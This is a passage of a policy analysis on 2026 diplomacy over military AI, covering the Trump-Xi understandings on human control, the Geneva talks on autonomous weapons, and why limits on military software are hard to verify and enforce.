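| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration, endorsed by 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

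Nobody can enforce these documents, so a government gives up little by endorsing one. Yet both powers declined to endorse the latest one, perhaps because critics can quote even a voluntary promise back at the government that made it.

Presidents Trump and Xi have since taken up the subject directly. Their May 2026 summit in Beijing set up boards for trade and investment but does not seem to have produced an agreement on AI. In Washington in September, they established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel, and the Greek site InfoCom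 noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to share.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the White House's new name for AI). China's state news agency was vaguer, saying that Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

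Even Bessent's version leaves many questions unresolved. If an AI agent shut down a Chinese port's computers, American officials might call it a minor cyber operation and Chinese officials a major attack. The understanding would also permit a strike on 1,000 targets as long as a person was involved, however briefly.

### What happened in Geneva?

A much larger group of countries has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

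An expert group adopted a report in early September to prepare for the treaty's review conference in November. American and Russian diplomats had already weakened the draft. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays The Washington Post, they removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable, and a provision that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike.

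In October, 163 countries voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine countries that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The main proposals before the conference differed on both timing and legal force:

| Who proposed it | Time allowed | Legal force |
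|---|---|---|
| Campaigners, the Red Cross and about a dozen countries | 1 year | Binding |
| The conference's chair | 2 years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | 5 years | Non-binding |

The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports that opponents of a binding treaty, including the United States, Russia and Israel, argue that the existing law of war is enough, while the Red Cross says it does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. But the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. It is hard to judge whether an attack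 is proportionate without knowing those things, so the Red Cross has the stronger argument, at least for weapons that roam widely or choose among many kinds of target.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union, and most of the bargaining moved to private talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the two-year plan for a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how its supporters then gave it up piece by piece to win over the two opponents. By Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", though the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia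 reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia. But diplomats involved said the American delegates sought consensus while Russia obstructed, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays The Guardian. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, though Brazil's ambassador said "nobody's innocent" (both remarks appear in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*). Russia's objections were enough to block the two o'clock text, so the Americans never had to reveal whether they would have accepted it.

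China's position is less clear. In October 2025, its Foreign Ministry supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", which lets Beijing decide when that is. A year later China abstained in New York, and a month after that Antena 3 listed it among the countries that voiced support or willingness for a new protocol. A French researcher quoted in The Straits Times calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity". It carries little risk for China while Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty. Other governments would find out how much China is willing to accept only if those two countries stopped.

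Under the final mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and can recommend that it become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding text was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Russia can still veto a binding protocol. The majority could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008. Their text would be stronger but would bind only the countries that joined. None of the United States, Russia and China has joined the cluster munitions treaty.

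### Most generative AI is outside the talks

The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons. A language model that drafts a campaign plan or ranks targets for an officer to approve is not one, so even the strongest proposal would not have covered most military generative AI. The strike on the school in Minab, for example, was outside the scope of the talks because people approved it. The provision closest to covering such cases was the human check on AI-identified targets, which the Americans and Russians deleted in September.

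SIPRI (2025) warned that governments may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. The two are hard to separate in practice. A commander could bring a planning agent within the scope of the weapons talks by letting it launch drones without asking, which might require changing only one permission in its settings.

### Why is a limit on software hard to verify?

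During the Cold War, the superpowers could check many of each other's promises by counting missile silos from satellites. Software has no comparable parts to count. Suppose the United States and China agreed that a person must approve every strike their software proposes. An inspector might see the approval screen working on Tuesday, and an engineer could turn it off with an update on Wednesday. Other copies of the software might be running on servers the inspector never visits.

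A rival watching the strikes can count the explosions, but it can't tell how many people reviewed the targets or whether they were paying attention.

A thorough inspection would reveal too much to a rival. To confirm that a model cannot order a strike, inspectors would need to see its instructions, the data it receives and the systems it controls, and this knowledge would also help them work out how to deceive the model.

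When detection is unlikely, penalties do little to discourage cheating. Suppose that secretly breaking a limit is worth 1 to a state, and that getting caught brings a penalty measured on the same scale. The penalty outweighs the gain only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1. If the chance is 90 percent, as it might be for a missile silo, a penalty of 1.2 is enough. If it is 5 percent, the penalty has to be above 20. Nuclear powers have few ways to punish each other that severely without risking a war.

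Records might help somewhat. Each military could log who approved which strike and give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone changed an entry. After a disputed incident, the military could reveal the relevant entries. Neither side would have to expose its systems in advance. The fingerprint would show that nobody had rewritten the log, but not that the entries were true.

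### Which limits would survive suspicion?

Neither side could be sure that the other was complying, so an agreement needs to last even when one suspects the other of cheating. It is most likely to last if it requires something a state would want to do anyway. For example, a commander needs software that works and obeys orders whether or not the enemy's software does. A limit that mainly slows a force down is less likely to last, because its value depends on the other side slowing down too.

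Each military would probably keep following shared testing standards even if its rival stopped. The two could agree, for instance, to test whether a model's advice changes when they reword a question or impose a deadline. An officer who learned that the rival was skipping these tests would still want the results for their own model, but would be less willing to keep any waiting period attached to the tests, because the delay gives the rival time to get ahead.

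Governments set up hotlines because they distrust each other, so distrust does not make hotlines useless. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The harder problem is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline also works only as fast as the people using it, so in a clash between automated systems the call could come far too late.

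Whether a state would report an AI incident depends on how likely its rival is to notice it. Suppose a misconfigured American agent breaks into a Chinese port's network. If China is likely to find the intrusion, the United States gains by explaining it first, even if China never reports its own mistakes. If China is unlikely to find it, a report would embarrass the United States and expose a capability without any benefit. The September channel will therefore probably be used only for accidents the other side is likely to detect. The rival might not believe even a prompt report, because a state could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Evidence such as the agent's instructions would settle the question, but it is also what the sender most wants to keep secret.

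The promise to reserve some decisions for people is strongest for nuclear weapons. If China automated its nuclear launches, an American president would have good reason to be alarmed but little reason to do the same. American missile submarines could still retaliate after an attack, so the president would not have to decide as fast as a machine. At the other extreme, ships already defend themselves automatically against incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow, and no navy is likely to give that up.

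Decisions to launch a major conventional operation are closer to the nuclear case. In the earlier example, a first mover needed 54 hours to plan an operation and move its forces, so an extra hour for senior officers to question the plan would add less than 2 percent. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and for decisions on this scale he is roughly right. He would be wrong about cyber operations or decisions on thousands of individual targets, where a state that kept careful human review could fall well behind one that had dropped it.

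Circuit breakers, the idea Scharre took from financial markets, need the most trust. An agreement might require both sides to suspend automated attacks for 30 minutes after a clash so that leaders could find out what had happened. If only one side paused, it could lose ships, so a state that expected its rival to keep attacking would not pause.

Careful design could reduce the risk. If each move took a minute and either side could resume as soon as it detected a violation, an honest state might lose a move or two instead of thirty. It would need to see the violation, which is feasible for missiles and aircraft at sea but often impossible in a computer network. A false alarm could also end the pause just when both sides needed it. A circuit breaker is therefore most promising for a small area of sea where each side can watch the other, and least promising for cyber operations, where the contest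 would be fastest.

### Does a lead make agreement easier?

A country with a lead can be careful and still stay ahead. If its models are six months ahead and it spends an extra month testing them, it is still five months ahead. But it can do this without an agreement, so it has less to gain from bargaining. It may also suspect that the follower wants to use the talks to catch up.

Trump made this argument after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He also said that China wanted to stop American progress. His suspicion is reasonable for some limits. A cap on new models would help China more than the United States, and detailed exchanges about testing could teach the PLA lessons it would otherwise have to learn from its own failures. His suspicion applies much less to a hotline or a rule about who orders a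 major attack, since neither would help China build a better model. The United States may even benefit from sharing some of what it knows, because if a faulty Chinese system could start a war by mistake, Americans are safer when the PLA tests it well.

The country that is ahead can also overestimate its lead. Trump said America was ahead by a year or more, about twice the lead that most measurements of the models show. A government that refuses to talk because it thinks it is far ahead may have to negotiate later, on worse terms.

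Russia does not fit this pattern. It is far from leading in frontier models, yet it did more than any other country to block the Geneva text. The likely reason is that it is fighting a war in which cheap autonomous drones are useful now. A country's current use of its weapons may therefore predict its position in the talks better than its rank in AI does.

The history of nuclear arms control suggests that agreement becomes easier when one side's lead has narrowed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missiles. By then both had satellites that could count the other's silos. The United States and China are already fairly close in AI models, but neither has a comparable way to check what AI systems the other has.
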